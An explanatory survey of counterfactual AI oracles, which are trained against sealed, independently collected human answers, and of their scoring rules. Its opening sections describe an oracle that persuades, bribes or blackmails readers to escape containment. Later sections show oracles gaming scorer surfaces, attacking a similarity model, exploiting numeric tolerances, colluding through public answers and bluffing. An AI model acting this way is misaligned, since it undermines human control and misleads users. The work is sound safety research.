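# Scoring an AI oracle's answers against independently collected human answers

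## An oracle scored against answers it could not influence

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. The design appeals to people worried about very capable AI because it seems to keep much of the usefulness while preventing most of the ways such a system could do harm. But someone or something has to grade the oracle's answers while it learns to answer well. One proposal is that nobody who reads the answers should grade them. On some questions, the oracle's answer stays hidden and people answer the same question on their own. A program then measures how closely the two answers agree and gives the oracle a higher reward for closer agreement.

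Training will push the oracle to produce whatever the program counts as agreement, so that definition matters a great deal. This arrangement is awkward, and the reasons for accepting it are easier to see if we start with the ordinary one, where people read the oracle's answer and then grade it.

### What goes wrong when people read the answer first

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the box around the oracle is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. But an oracle that knew enough about its readers might still use its answers to persuade, bribe or blackmail them, or might give an answer that led several steps later to its own release. In the paper's model, the oracle chooses one output from a list, and at least one output on the list gets it out of the box and earns it the largest possible reward. An oracle that maximises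 reward and is clever enough to find that output will choose it. Nobody knows whether a real system would be that capable. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should give some assurance about weaker ones too.

An answer can sway its grader without anything as drastic as a jailbreak. If a grader reads an answer before marking it, anything that raises the mark is rewarded, including a confident tone or flattery. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, works like this, because people rate outputs and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, object that the method explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators, and that this adds to a pressure towards outputs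 that steer the world rather than simply inform the user.

When a question is about the future, an oracle's answer can change the outcome it is graded against, however careful the grader is. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) imagine an oracle that forecasts share prices and predicts that a certain stock will be worth nothing in a week. If enough traders see the forecast before it is graded and trust it, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the grader will correctly give the forecast full marks.

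### The scheme, step by step

The remedy is to cut the path from the answer to whatever the grader will compare it with. With human answers as the standard of comparison, it goes like this:

1. An operator puts a question to the oracle, along with any background material.
2. The oracle answers, and software seals the answer where no person can read it.
3. A random draw, which the oracle has no way to predict, settles whether this will be a *scored episode*, meaning one in which no person sees the oracle's answer and a program scores it.
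4. In a scored episode, a person or a panel receives the question alone and writes a *human answer*.
5. A program, the *scorer*, takes the oracle's answer and the human answer and returns a number.
6. The oracle gets that number as its reward, and training adjusts the oracle accordingly. The oracle's answer stays unread.
7. In every other episode the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people open the answer and make use of it.

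Armstrong and O'Rourke call the scored case an "erasure" event. They call an oracle trained this way a counterfactual oracle because it answers as if nobody would read what it says.

The draw comes after the answer so that the oracle can't tell scored episodes from unscored ones. It earns zero in an unscored episode whatever it writes, so if it could tell them apart, the reward would not favour good answers in the episodes that people use. Because it can't, it has to commit to one answer that will serve in either case. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, treats this as a formal guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post on the website Arbital. He argues that as long as the learner cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the training cases and those where people rely on it, so good behaviour in training has to carry over. He also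 thinks the precaution is overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator for it.

Each episode must also stand alone. The oracle receives its reward by the end of the episode, and training should give it no stake in later ones. Otherwise, it might gain by slanting one answer to make a later question easier. Armstrong sets out this condition in *Contest* (2019), a public call for good questions to put to an oracle.

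The human answer also has to be independent in practice. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators never to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence the design was meant to remove. A panel member who quietly asks another AI system the question would cause much the same problem.

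### The reward, and what it makes the oracle predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E × S

where E is the event that the episode is a scored one, I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the score. In their version the oracle predicts some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and S depends on F and on the oracle's output o. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value and P for a probability, the reward the oracle can expect from output o, before the draw, is

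𝔼[R | o] = P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] + P(not E) × 0.

Look at the right-hand term first. It is zero for every output, including the output that would talk a reader into opening the box, so persuading readers earns nothing. In the left-hand term, P(E) multiplies the score of every output equally. It cannot change which output comes out on top (assuming the oracle has no means of tampering with the draw), and this is why scored episodes can be rare. What remains is the expected score given that nobody reads the answer. And if nobody reads o, then o cannot affect F:

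𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E).

Suppose S is a score whose average is highest when the forecast equals the expected value of F, as with a squared-error penalty. The best output is then o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the prediction. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a causal diagram. They draw the actual world beside a counterfactual copy in which no one reads the answer, and they let the reward depend only on the copy. The answer's effects on the actual world then can't raise the reward, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

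A small experiment in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper shows both the benefit and the drawback. They trained a simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. When the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6. The network learned only from scored episodes, in which nobody saw its prediction. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not. Under these rules, a perfectly trained oracle's public predictions are off by 30% of the undisturbed profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if the questions are spread evenly over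 the companies.

An oracle graded on the public outcomes would predict 10.5 for the same company, because that is the prediction that comes true once published (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5). It would have a perfect record, but it would have achieved this by raising the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6 and is wrong about what happens next, but it can't gain any reward by influencing the outcome.

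Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the question. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking for predictions that assume the answer has no effect. He points out that this assumption is plainly false once somebody has read the answer, so if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a world it did not influence rather than the real one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by contrast, recommends such questions as a way to "sandbox" an AI virtually, and cites Armstrong's work for it. Heitzig's objection seems right for share prices, but it has much less force for a question about why something happened last week, because reading the answer cannot change the cause.

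Bengio and colleagues go further than hiding answers by proposing a "disinterested" predictor, one with no stake in what its predictions bring about. They would train it on a fixed body of data and never use the effects of its deployed predictions as a training signal. Armstrong and O'Rourke take a reward-maximising oracle as given and prevent its readers from affecting its reward, whereas Bengio and colleagues hope their training will make the system very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

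### From measured outcomes to human answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheme needs an outcome that an automatic system can record, and they acknowledge that this is restrictive. For example, asking the oracle whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone actually tests the treatment in a scored episode. Many of the questions people would like to ask an oracle have no outcome that can be recorded this way, or none within a reasonable time. For these questions, the program can compare the oracle's answer with a written human answer instead.

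Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, also on Arbital, describes predicting a human response and only occasionally collecting one. He has in mind autonomous systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Whenever such a system needs a human judgement, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. On heads, it consults a person. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on the prediction. At that rate a person gives an opinion on one decision in 100,000, so they can spend hours on a choice that the system makes in seconds. The "person" could also be a group. Christiano mentions a whole democracy as the extreme case, with a few practical issues.

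Armstrong's contest drew several entries along these lines. Evan Hubinger proposed that in a scored episode a human should answer the question and an automated system, such as a language model, should compare that answer with the oracle's. He thought a usable measure of distance between two texts would not be that hard to make. In another entry, the oracle would predict the best posts on a research forum, and a machine-learning model would measure how similar the predictions were to the posts that people went on to write. That entry included a warning that if the model was not secure, the oracle might produce text that attacked it, and the designers might have to fall back on a simpler measure. When Armstrong announced the prizes in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), he judged that the best uses of a counterfactual oracle had it report what people would have achieved if they had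 done the work themselves.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, connected these ideas. In his account, an erasure just means that the current episode has become a training example, and Christiano's oversight is a counterfactual oracle applied to imitating people. The scheme is supervised learning (training on questions paired with correct answers, or labels) that continues while the system is in use and chooses its training examples at random. Dai emphasizes that the oracle must have no causal influence on the label, so its output should stay in a protected system until it is scored.

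In a comment thread from the same month, Wei Dai defended the use of human labels. The other commenter thought a counterfactual oracle could handle only questions that a machine can check. They argued that if people took part in a scored episode, the oracle would have a reason to trick them into building an unsafe AI, which would take over and set the official answer to whatever the oracle had written. Wei Dai replied that people can safely see the question and answer it, so long as they never see the oracle's answer. The trick works only if a person reads that answer, and in a scored episode only a program does.

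The other commenter found this reasonable but cautioned that similarity metrics are complicated even in theory, and that a lot would probably depend on how someone defined this one. The reservation is fair, and it counts against Wei Dai's argument, which relied on the metric being simple enough to secure (he later became less sure that simplicity was enough). A simple comparison of two strings of text offers little to attack, but it also can't detect when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

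### A closed bridge, and some terms

Suppose people are asked why a bridge has closed. Answering independently, 35% of the people who might sit on the panel would write "flood damage", 22% would write "corrosion", 18% would write "rust" and 25% would write "don't know". These percentages are the *answer distribution*, the probability of each answer that a person from the panel might give. "Corrosion" and "rust" name the same cause here, so 40% of people would blame that cause, although each word on its own is less common than "flood damage".

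An oracle that knew these figures exactly would still have to decide what to write, and its best choice depends on how answers are scored. A score is *incentive compatible* if reporting your honest belief is the best strategy under it. Many everyday incentives don't meet this condition. For example, a weather forecaster who loses pay only when it rains without warning should forecast rain every day, whatever she believes. For the oracle, the relevant belief is about what the panel would write, which may not be the real reason the bridge closed.

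*Strictly proper* is a narrower term, for scores that apply when the forecaster reports a set of probabilities instead of a single answer. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score is highest only when the reported probabilities match the forecaster's beliefs. A rule that gave every forecast the same score would be proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast would score no better than any other. Armstrong and O'Rourke use "proper" in a related sense for a forecast of a single number, where the best report is the expected value.

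A *gameable surface* is a feature of the scorer that lets an answer score higher without containing more correct information. Language models used in place of human judges have some well-measured ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that such models showed an 89.5% preference for structured responses and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones, and that across all the biases tested they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. If a model with those biases compared answers about the bridge, an oracle might score higher by putting "flood damage" under a heading and padding it out to a paragraph.

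## What the human answers make the oracle predict

A better scorer might fix the faults that let an oracle raise its score with headings and padding. But even with a perfect scorer, the oracle would still be predicting what people write. Where people are wrong, it would score highest by making the same mistakes.

### When most people share a mistake

Suppose the question is why summer is warmer than winter, and 70% of the people who might answer think the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, 25% correctly name the tilt of the Earth's axis, and 5% write "don't know". The scorer gives one point when the oracle's answer means the same thing as the human's, and it judges this without error. An oracle that fully understands the seasons can expect 0.25 points for answering that the tilt is the cause and 0.70 for answering that the distance is, so training pushes it to give the distance answer.

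Asking for probabilities helps a little. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the oracle would report 70%, 25% and 5%, so a reader would see the right answer listed, but nothing in the report would mark it as right. With or without probabilities, the oracle scores best by answering according to its honest beliefs about the panel, which is all that incentive compatibility requires. A reader can be misled by taking the output as an answer to the original question.

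Christiano argues on Arbital that with a strong predictor, any failure is either the predictor's own error or one that human oversight would have produced anyway. That is reassuring for decisions people would otherwise have made themselves, but much less so for someone who wants an oracle because people don't know the answer.

Language models learn to make human mistakes when they are trained on human data, and tend to be bad at it before then. In *ChatBench* (2025), a model that simulated people working with a chatbot could not replicate their mistakes and greatly overestimated how often they got the right answer. After fine-tuning on real conversations, it came closer to the real spread of results. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) compares simulated students with real ones. On ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, the weakest third of real students averaged 22% and the strongest third 61%. A model that only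 role-played the students scored 83% for both groups. The paper's own simulator, built to model how students behave, scored 15% and 68%.

Experts make mistakes too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions meant to test the strongest AI models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had specialists check the set, confirmed only 668 items as written, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the items where the question or official answer had been wrong, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the corrections. Where the official answer was wrong, an oracle trained to match it would have lost reward for answering correctly.

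*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam had an incorrect or physically impossible official answer. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the organisers admitted only questions that leading models had failed, which favours questions with a wrong official answer. An audit in *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of clinical nutrition questions, found that about one in ten expert answers was contestable.

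### Whose answer to collect

Operators can change what the oracle learns by changing who answers and how much time they get. The cheapest option is to ask one random person, which costs a few minutes of pay per scored episode. The oracle then learns to predict what such a person is likely to say. On the seasons question, it would answer that the seasons are caused by Earth's distance from the Sun.

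A panel of 20 costs 20 times as much as a single answer. If the scorer keeps all the answers and the oracle reports probabilities, the oracle learns how opinion divides, including that a quarter of people name the tilt. But if the scorer reduces the panel to a majority verdict, the minority answers are lost and the verdict is more consistently wrong. A majority blames the distance 84% of the time with five independent members and 98% of the time with 25. Larger panels are more reliable only if each member is more likely than not to be right.

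The third choice is to give someone a long time to think. This is practical because people are rarely consulted, and Christiano expects the extra time to reduce human error. A working week takes about 2,400 times as long as a one-minute reply, but someone with a week and a library will probably find out about the tilt. If 90% of such people would, then explaining the tilt becomes the oracle's best answer. The oracle is then predicting what people would conclude after a week of research, and a reader gets the prediction without waiting that long.

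Christiano sees two limits on how rare the consultations can be. The first is that people who step in once a century may have forgotten what they are supposed to do, though one person can stay in practice by covering thousands of machines. The second is that a weak system needs regular examples to train on, though a sophisticated one can learn from related evidence. For example, a sophisticated system that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can expect that person to object to a plan that involves dropping them. Christiano also suggests testing whether an AI predicts the result of extended deliberation better than a person deciding on the spot does.

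### One answer or many

It may seem unfair to grade an oracle on one person's reply, since that person might be unusual. But one reply is enough to make honesty the best strategy. Write o for the oracle's output, H for the human answer and p_k for the share of people who would give answer k. The expected score is

𝔼[S(o, H)] = Σ_k p_k S(o, k).

If *n* people answer and the scorer averages the *n* scores, the expected value is exactly the same for every o, so the best o is the same too. It's like grading a weather forecaster who said there was a 70% chance of rain. Any single day is either wet or dry, but under a strictly proper rule she still does best to report what she believes. (A majority verdict is different, because it merges the answers before scoring them.)

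More answers make the reward less noisy. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of the average of *n* judgments as

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the variance of one judgment and ρ is the correlation between judgments. On the seasons question, blaming the distance earns one point 70% of the time, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.46. Ten independent answerers bring that down to 0.14. If their answers correlate at 0.2, perhaps because the operator recruited them all from one office, ten people bring it down only to 0.24, and no number of extra people can get it below about 0.20.

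Training averages over many questions, so it is usually better to spread the answers across more questions. Suppose the operators can afford *N* answers and collect *n* per question. If expected scores vary between questions with variance *B*, and answers to the same question add variance *W*, the average score has variance (*nB* + *W*)/*N*, which is smallest at *n* = 1. Finding and preparing questions also costs money, which can make it better to collect a few answers per question. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found a similar tradeoff in essay marking. One human rater needed at least four prompts per task type to reach the target reliability, while two raters needed only two prompts, for the same total number of ratings.

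Larger panels are worthwhile when the operators need a dependable figure for a particular question, such as in an audit of the oracle. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of meaning, it would take about 14 raters per item to get an average rating with a reliability of 0.90 without context, and 25 to 29 with context. The best number also depends on the analysis. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), it rose from 40 to 100 raters per item on one dataset once the analysis tracked how each rater behaved across items.

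Collecting a single answer per question also doesn't show how much people disagree. *IndoNutriQA* had only one author for each answer, so it could not report the usual agreement statistics and needed a separate audit. Operators could collect one answer for most training questions and several for a random sample.

### How much careful people disagree

People often reach different answers even after long deliberation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a project in which 457 analysts re-examined one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts worked on each claim, using the original data and their own best judgement. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For only 34 of the 100 claims did every analyst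 who worked on the claim reach the original conclusion.

Analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the original results noticeably more often, although most rated themselves highly. The analysts had seen the published study, which may have drawn some of them towards its conclusion, so people who had never seen it might disagree more. The agreement rate also depended heavily on the definition of agreement, with 34% of the estimated effects falling within a narrow band around the original and 57% within a band four times as wide.

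Doctors disagree less often on a simpler task. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two per case, judged whether an AI's medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh or lenient panel members would change little. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. It therefore seems sensible to work on writing complete questions, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

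Agreement was lower when experts compared research reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model trained on these judgments, but the ceiling could be higher. If experts split 83% to 17% on every pair, two random experts would agree about 72% of the time, while a model that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a random expert 83% of the time. An oracle can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no information they lack.

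At the low end of human agreement, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a non-expert and a professional annotation team label 90 items from scientific abstracts. They gave the same label 41% to 44% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two leading AI models labelling the same items reached 0.60. When human agreement is this low, one person's label is a weak predictor of another's.

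### Answerers who use AI

Sealing the oracle's output prevents the people answering from seeing it, but their answers must also not come from another system that reasons similarly to the oracle. People paid to answer questions online often submit answers from such systems.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copying a question and pasting in a reply. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm who had used AI. When they asked a separate Prolific group not to use it, they flagged nobody. However, 8% of a group of 50 is only four people, so this is weak evidence that asking works. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI,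 and 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "yes" or "traffic jam".

Other measurements from the period vary widely. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% had apparently outsourced their answers despite deterrents. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident AI involvement in up to 45% of submissions, and cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used AI after being asked not to. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can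 yet reliably tell authentic answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting.

Answerers' use of AI changes the mixture of answers the oracle has to predict. Suppose chatbots always explain the seasons correctly. If 8% of answerers paste in a chatbot's reply, the share naming the tilt rises from 25% to 31%, and blaming the distance still scores best. The correct answer starts to score best once about 31% of answerers paste in a chatbot's reply. AI use can make the collected answers more accurate, and the keystroke study found that people who outsourced their answers outperformed the rest. But the human answers are then no longer a check on AI. If chatbots share a misconception, the oracle will learn it from the pasted replies, and if the chatbot is a copy of the oracle, the oracle can score well by writing whatever its copies usually write.

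A panel contaminated by chatbot use can also look unusually good. Xu and Malkin found that AI-assisted answers were closer to each other in meaning than unassisted ones, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347. An operator who took agreement as a sign of quality might prefer the contaminated panel. Extra members of that panel would add little, because their errors would be correlated.

Having people answer under supervision in a room without internet access would prevent most AI use, but it is expensive and hard to combine with giving them a week and a library. Velutharambath and colleagues expect AI-assisted text to appear in ordinary web pages too, so answerers could pick it up without using a chatbot. An archive frozen before such text became common would be safer, but useless for questions about recent events. Even checking answers for mistakes can reintroduce AI influence,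 since models can be used for that too. Zhai and colleagues used them to help find and repair faulty exam items.

### Several oracles and the same question

Another oracle's published answers can influence people just as a chatbot can. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined several groups building counterfactual oracles, each with its own random draws to decide when an answer is hidden. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the others' answers usually aren't, so the oracles could learn from each other and make manipulative predictions. Wei Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example.

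On the seasons question, two rival oracles can get stuck on the same answer without either intending any manipulation. Suppose their answers are rarely hidden, and half of all answerers repeat any oracle's answer they have read. If both oracles have settled on "don't know", then whenever one is being scored, the other's "don't know" is almost always public. About 52% of people will write "don't know" and 35% will blame the distance, so neither oracle can score better by changing its answer. Two oracles that had settled on the tilt or the distance would be just as stuck.

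The warning from Armstrong and O'Rourke against putting a question to a second oracle once the first one's answer is hidden rests on a similar calculation. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are hidden, and F the quantity they predict. The operators want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value with neither answer made public. But the first oracle's reward depends only on its own answer being hidden, so it reports

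𝔼(F | E₁) = P(E₂ | E₁) × 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂) + P(not E₂ | E₁) × 𝔼(F | E₁, not E₂).

If answers are hidden 1% of the time, the second term, in which the second oracle's answer is public, carries 99% of the weight.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a fictional company makes a profit of 6 if left alone and 7.8 if an oracle publicly predicts 6. If the operators stop after two oracles, the second predicts 6. The first predicts 7.78, which assumes a 99% chance that people will read the second's prediction. If the operators keep asking new oracles until they get an answer they can read, some prediction always becomes public. An oracle that assumes its successors will make the same prediction will predict 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that hiding answers was supposed to prevent.

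A single random draw could decide whether to hide all the oracles' answers. E₁ and E₂ would then always happen together, so 𝔼(F | E₁) would equal 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂). This is easy enough inside one organisation, and Armstrong and O'Rourke already let a single oracle answer many questions under one draw by adding up the scores. Rival companies would have to agree to share a draw and to go without any oracle's answer whenever the draw hid them.

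*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) instead makes several predictors compete. Each predictor forecasts what would follow from each available action, and its reward is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If a forecast steers the decision towards an action with a more predictable outcome, the others' accuracy also rises, so the gain cancels out.

Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without that care and 20% with it. A single predictor rewarded for accuracy does best by predicting exactly 70%, because these patients then don't get the care and their actual risk of 90% is fairly close to the forecast. If several predictors compete and each forecasts the risk both with and without the care, honest forecasts are optimal, at least if the predictors know the true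 probabilities and don't collude. Competition can't make a contaminated panel independent, though, because predictors scored against answers pasted from a chatbot would still be competing to predict the chatbot's answers.

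## Exact match

The calculations about the seasons assumed a scorer that always recognises when two answers mean the same thing. A much simpler scorer checks only whether they are the same text. It gives the oracle one point if its answer is identical to the human answer and nothing otherwise. Statisticians call this the 0-1 score:

S(o, H) = 1 if o = H, and 0 if o ≠ H.

### What the 0-1 score rewards

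With p_k again standing for the share of people who would give answer k, the expected score of output o is

𝔼[S(o, H)] = Σ_k p_k S(o, k) = p_o,

because every term except k = o is zero. The best output is therefore the one with the largest p_o, which is the *modal answer*, the single most probable answer.

For the closed bridge, the oracle gets the highest expected score, 0.35 points, by answering "flood damage". Although 40% of people blame corrosion, some write "rust" and others write "corrosion". Exact match treats these as completely different answers, so each has a lower expected score than "flood damage".

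The score also gives the oracle no reason to express how sure it is. It would write "flood damage" whether 35% or 95% of people would do the same, so a reader can't tell how common that answer is. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to forecast news events and found that rewarding accuracy alone, as exact match does, hurt calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of being right. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking for the most likely value together with its probability, but that needs a different score.

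### Repairs, and what they let through

Most repairs to exact match change the *matching relation*, the rule that decides which differently worded answers count as the same. An output's expected score is then the share of people whose answers match it, so the oracle does best by giving the answer that matches the most people's answers.

Before comparing the two texts, the scorer can normalise them by putting both into lower case and removing stray spaces and punctuation. Widely used checkers get this wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers to maths problems in ways that could not change their meaning, and ran them through four checkers. The acceptance rate ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one popular library in its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop or line break at the end was often enough to cause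 one. Two settings of that library disagreed on half of the rewritten answers.

These failures are easy to fix, but a careless fix can make different answers match. For example, deleting all punctuation turns "1.5" into "15". Tidying the text also won't match synonyms such as "rust" and "corrosion".

Exact match can accept different names for the same thing if each question has a list of aliases. *What's in a Name?* (2021) took its lists from Freebase, a large database of facts, and gave an answer a point if it matched any name on the list. When the official answer was Sun Life Stadium, for example, Joe Robbie Stadium and several other names for the same place also counted. *CFMatch* (2024) drew on Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, which volunteers keep updating.

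If a list pairs "corrosion" with "rust", either word earns 0.40 points and beats "flood damage". But if the list also includes "structural damage" as an acceptable version of all three, that answer matches 75% of people, and the oracle scores highest by giving the vaguest answer available. To avoid this, the list has to sort answers into groups that don't overlap.

Sealing the oracle's answers makes these lists harder to maintain. The maker of an ordinary benchmark can add a missing name after noticing that the program rejected a correct answer. The oracle's operators would have to build the list in advance or from the human answers alone, though they could still use the oracle's answers from unscored episodes to find gaps.

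For numbers and formulas, the scorer can convert both answers to a standard (canonical) form, so that "1/2" matches "0.5". Writing enough conversion rules takes a lot of work. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, point out that rule-based programs have difficulty matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90° in geometry.

Many programs also allow a small numerical difference. One of the checkers that Xin tested accepts a difference of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right number was below 10,000, and accepted them all from 10,000 upwards. An oracle could exploit this by answering 10,001 when half the panel would write 10,000 and the other half 10,002. That answer matches both and always scores a point, although nobody on the panel believes it. This is the same fault as with the overlapping aliases, and rounding both numbers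 before comparing them removes it.

If the oracle and the people choose from the same multiple-choice options, the scorer doesn't have to interpret wording. People who would have written "rust" now tick "corrosion", which wins with 40%. A short list also leaves an oracle little room to manipulate its readers in the unscored episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a separate design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which relies only on a short list and limits it to answers the operators consider safe.

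The drawback of a fixed list is that somebody has to think of the options first. Chandak and colleagues avoid fixed lists because the most important events to forecast are often ones that nobody anticipated. They also object that bad reasoning has a 50% chance of getting a yes/no question right, so training will often reinforce it. A list can also suggest answers to people. Someone who would have written "don't know" may tick "corrosion" because it looks plausible, which changes the distribution the oracle is predicting.

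**Partial credit.** With a panel, the scorer can give more credit when more people agree with the oracle. For example, if ten people answer, the oracle could get a third of a point for each person who gave its answer, up to a maximum of one point. "Flood damage" would then average 0.88 points, "don't know" 0.72, "corrosion" 0.66 and "rust" 0.56. Less common answers no longer score close to zero, and the reward is less noisy. But the order stays the same, because at least three people are always more likely to give a more common answer. The cap also means that an answer 60% of people give averages more than 0.99 points, almost the same as one everybody gives.

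### How often string matching rejects correct answers

Most of the measurements come from training language models on mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with a reference. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such programs and found that the rule-based ones err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On 500 maths problems, one rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

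Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three popular rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. That share was 78% on a harder set of problems and below 60% on general science questions. The checkers also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved complicated problems whose answers the rules could not handle.

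In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-examine 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these to be correct, and when people reviewed 200 of those judgements, they disagreed with one. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not the share of all correct answers that the checker rejects. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in one of the answers, followed by formatting and notation.

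All these programs already do some normalising, and several can compare formulas, so a bare comparison of strings would do worse. For short factual questions, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared two automatic graders with human labels on 240 replies. A program that matched aliases agreed with the labels 83.8% of the time, and a language model 97.1%. (The labels also recorded whether the reply had declined to answer, so some of the disagreements had nothing to do with names.)

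How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow training, whereas errors tied to some feature of the answer can change what a model learns. Wrong rejections do slow training, because a model learns nothing from a question on which every attempt scores zero. At one point in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the checker found no correct attempt on 50% of the questions, when the true figure was about 35%.

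An oracle scored against people's answers will also learn which wording they prefer. That is harmless if they prefer "1/2" to "0.5", since a reader can use either, but it matters when the wording determines which meaning scores highest, as in the bridge example. More training data won't correct this, because "flood damage" is the most common string.

One compromise is to keep the simple program and have a language model reconsider only the answers the program rejects, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does. Huang and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, and the average score of the model they trained rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. However, an oracle can then gain by fooling the language model.

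### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring of this kind teaches models to bluff. They consider graders that give every answer either one point or zero, and always give zero for "I don't know". If a model assigns some answer even a 1% chance of being right, that answer has an expected score of 0.01, so a model maximizing its expected score should never say "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that response.

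*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the analysis, gives an example from a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked it below o4-mini.

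Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

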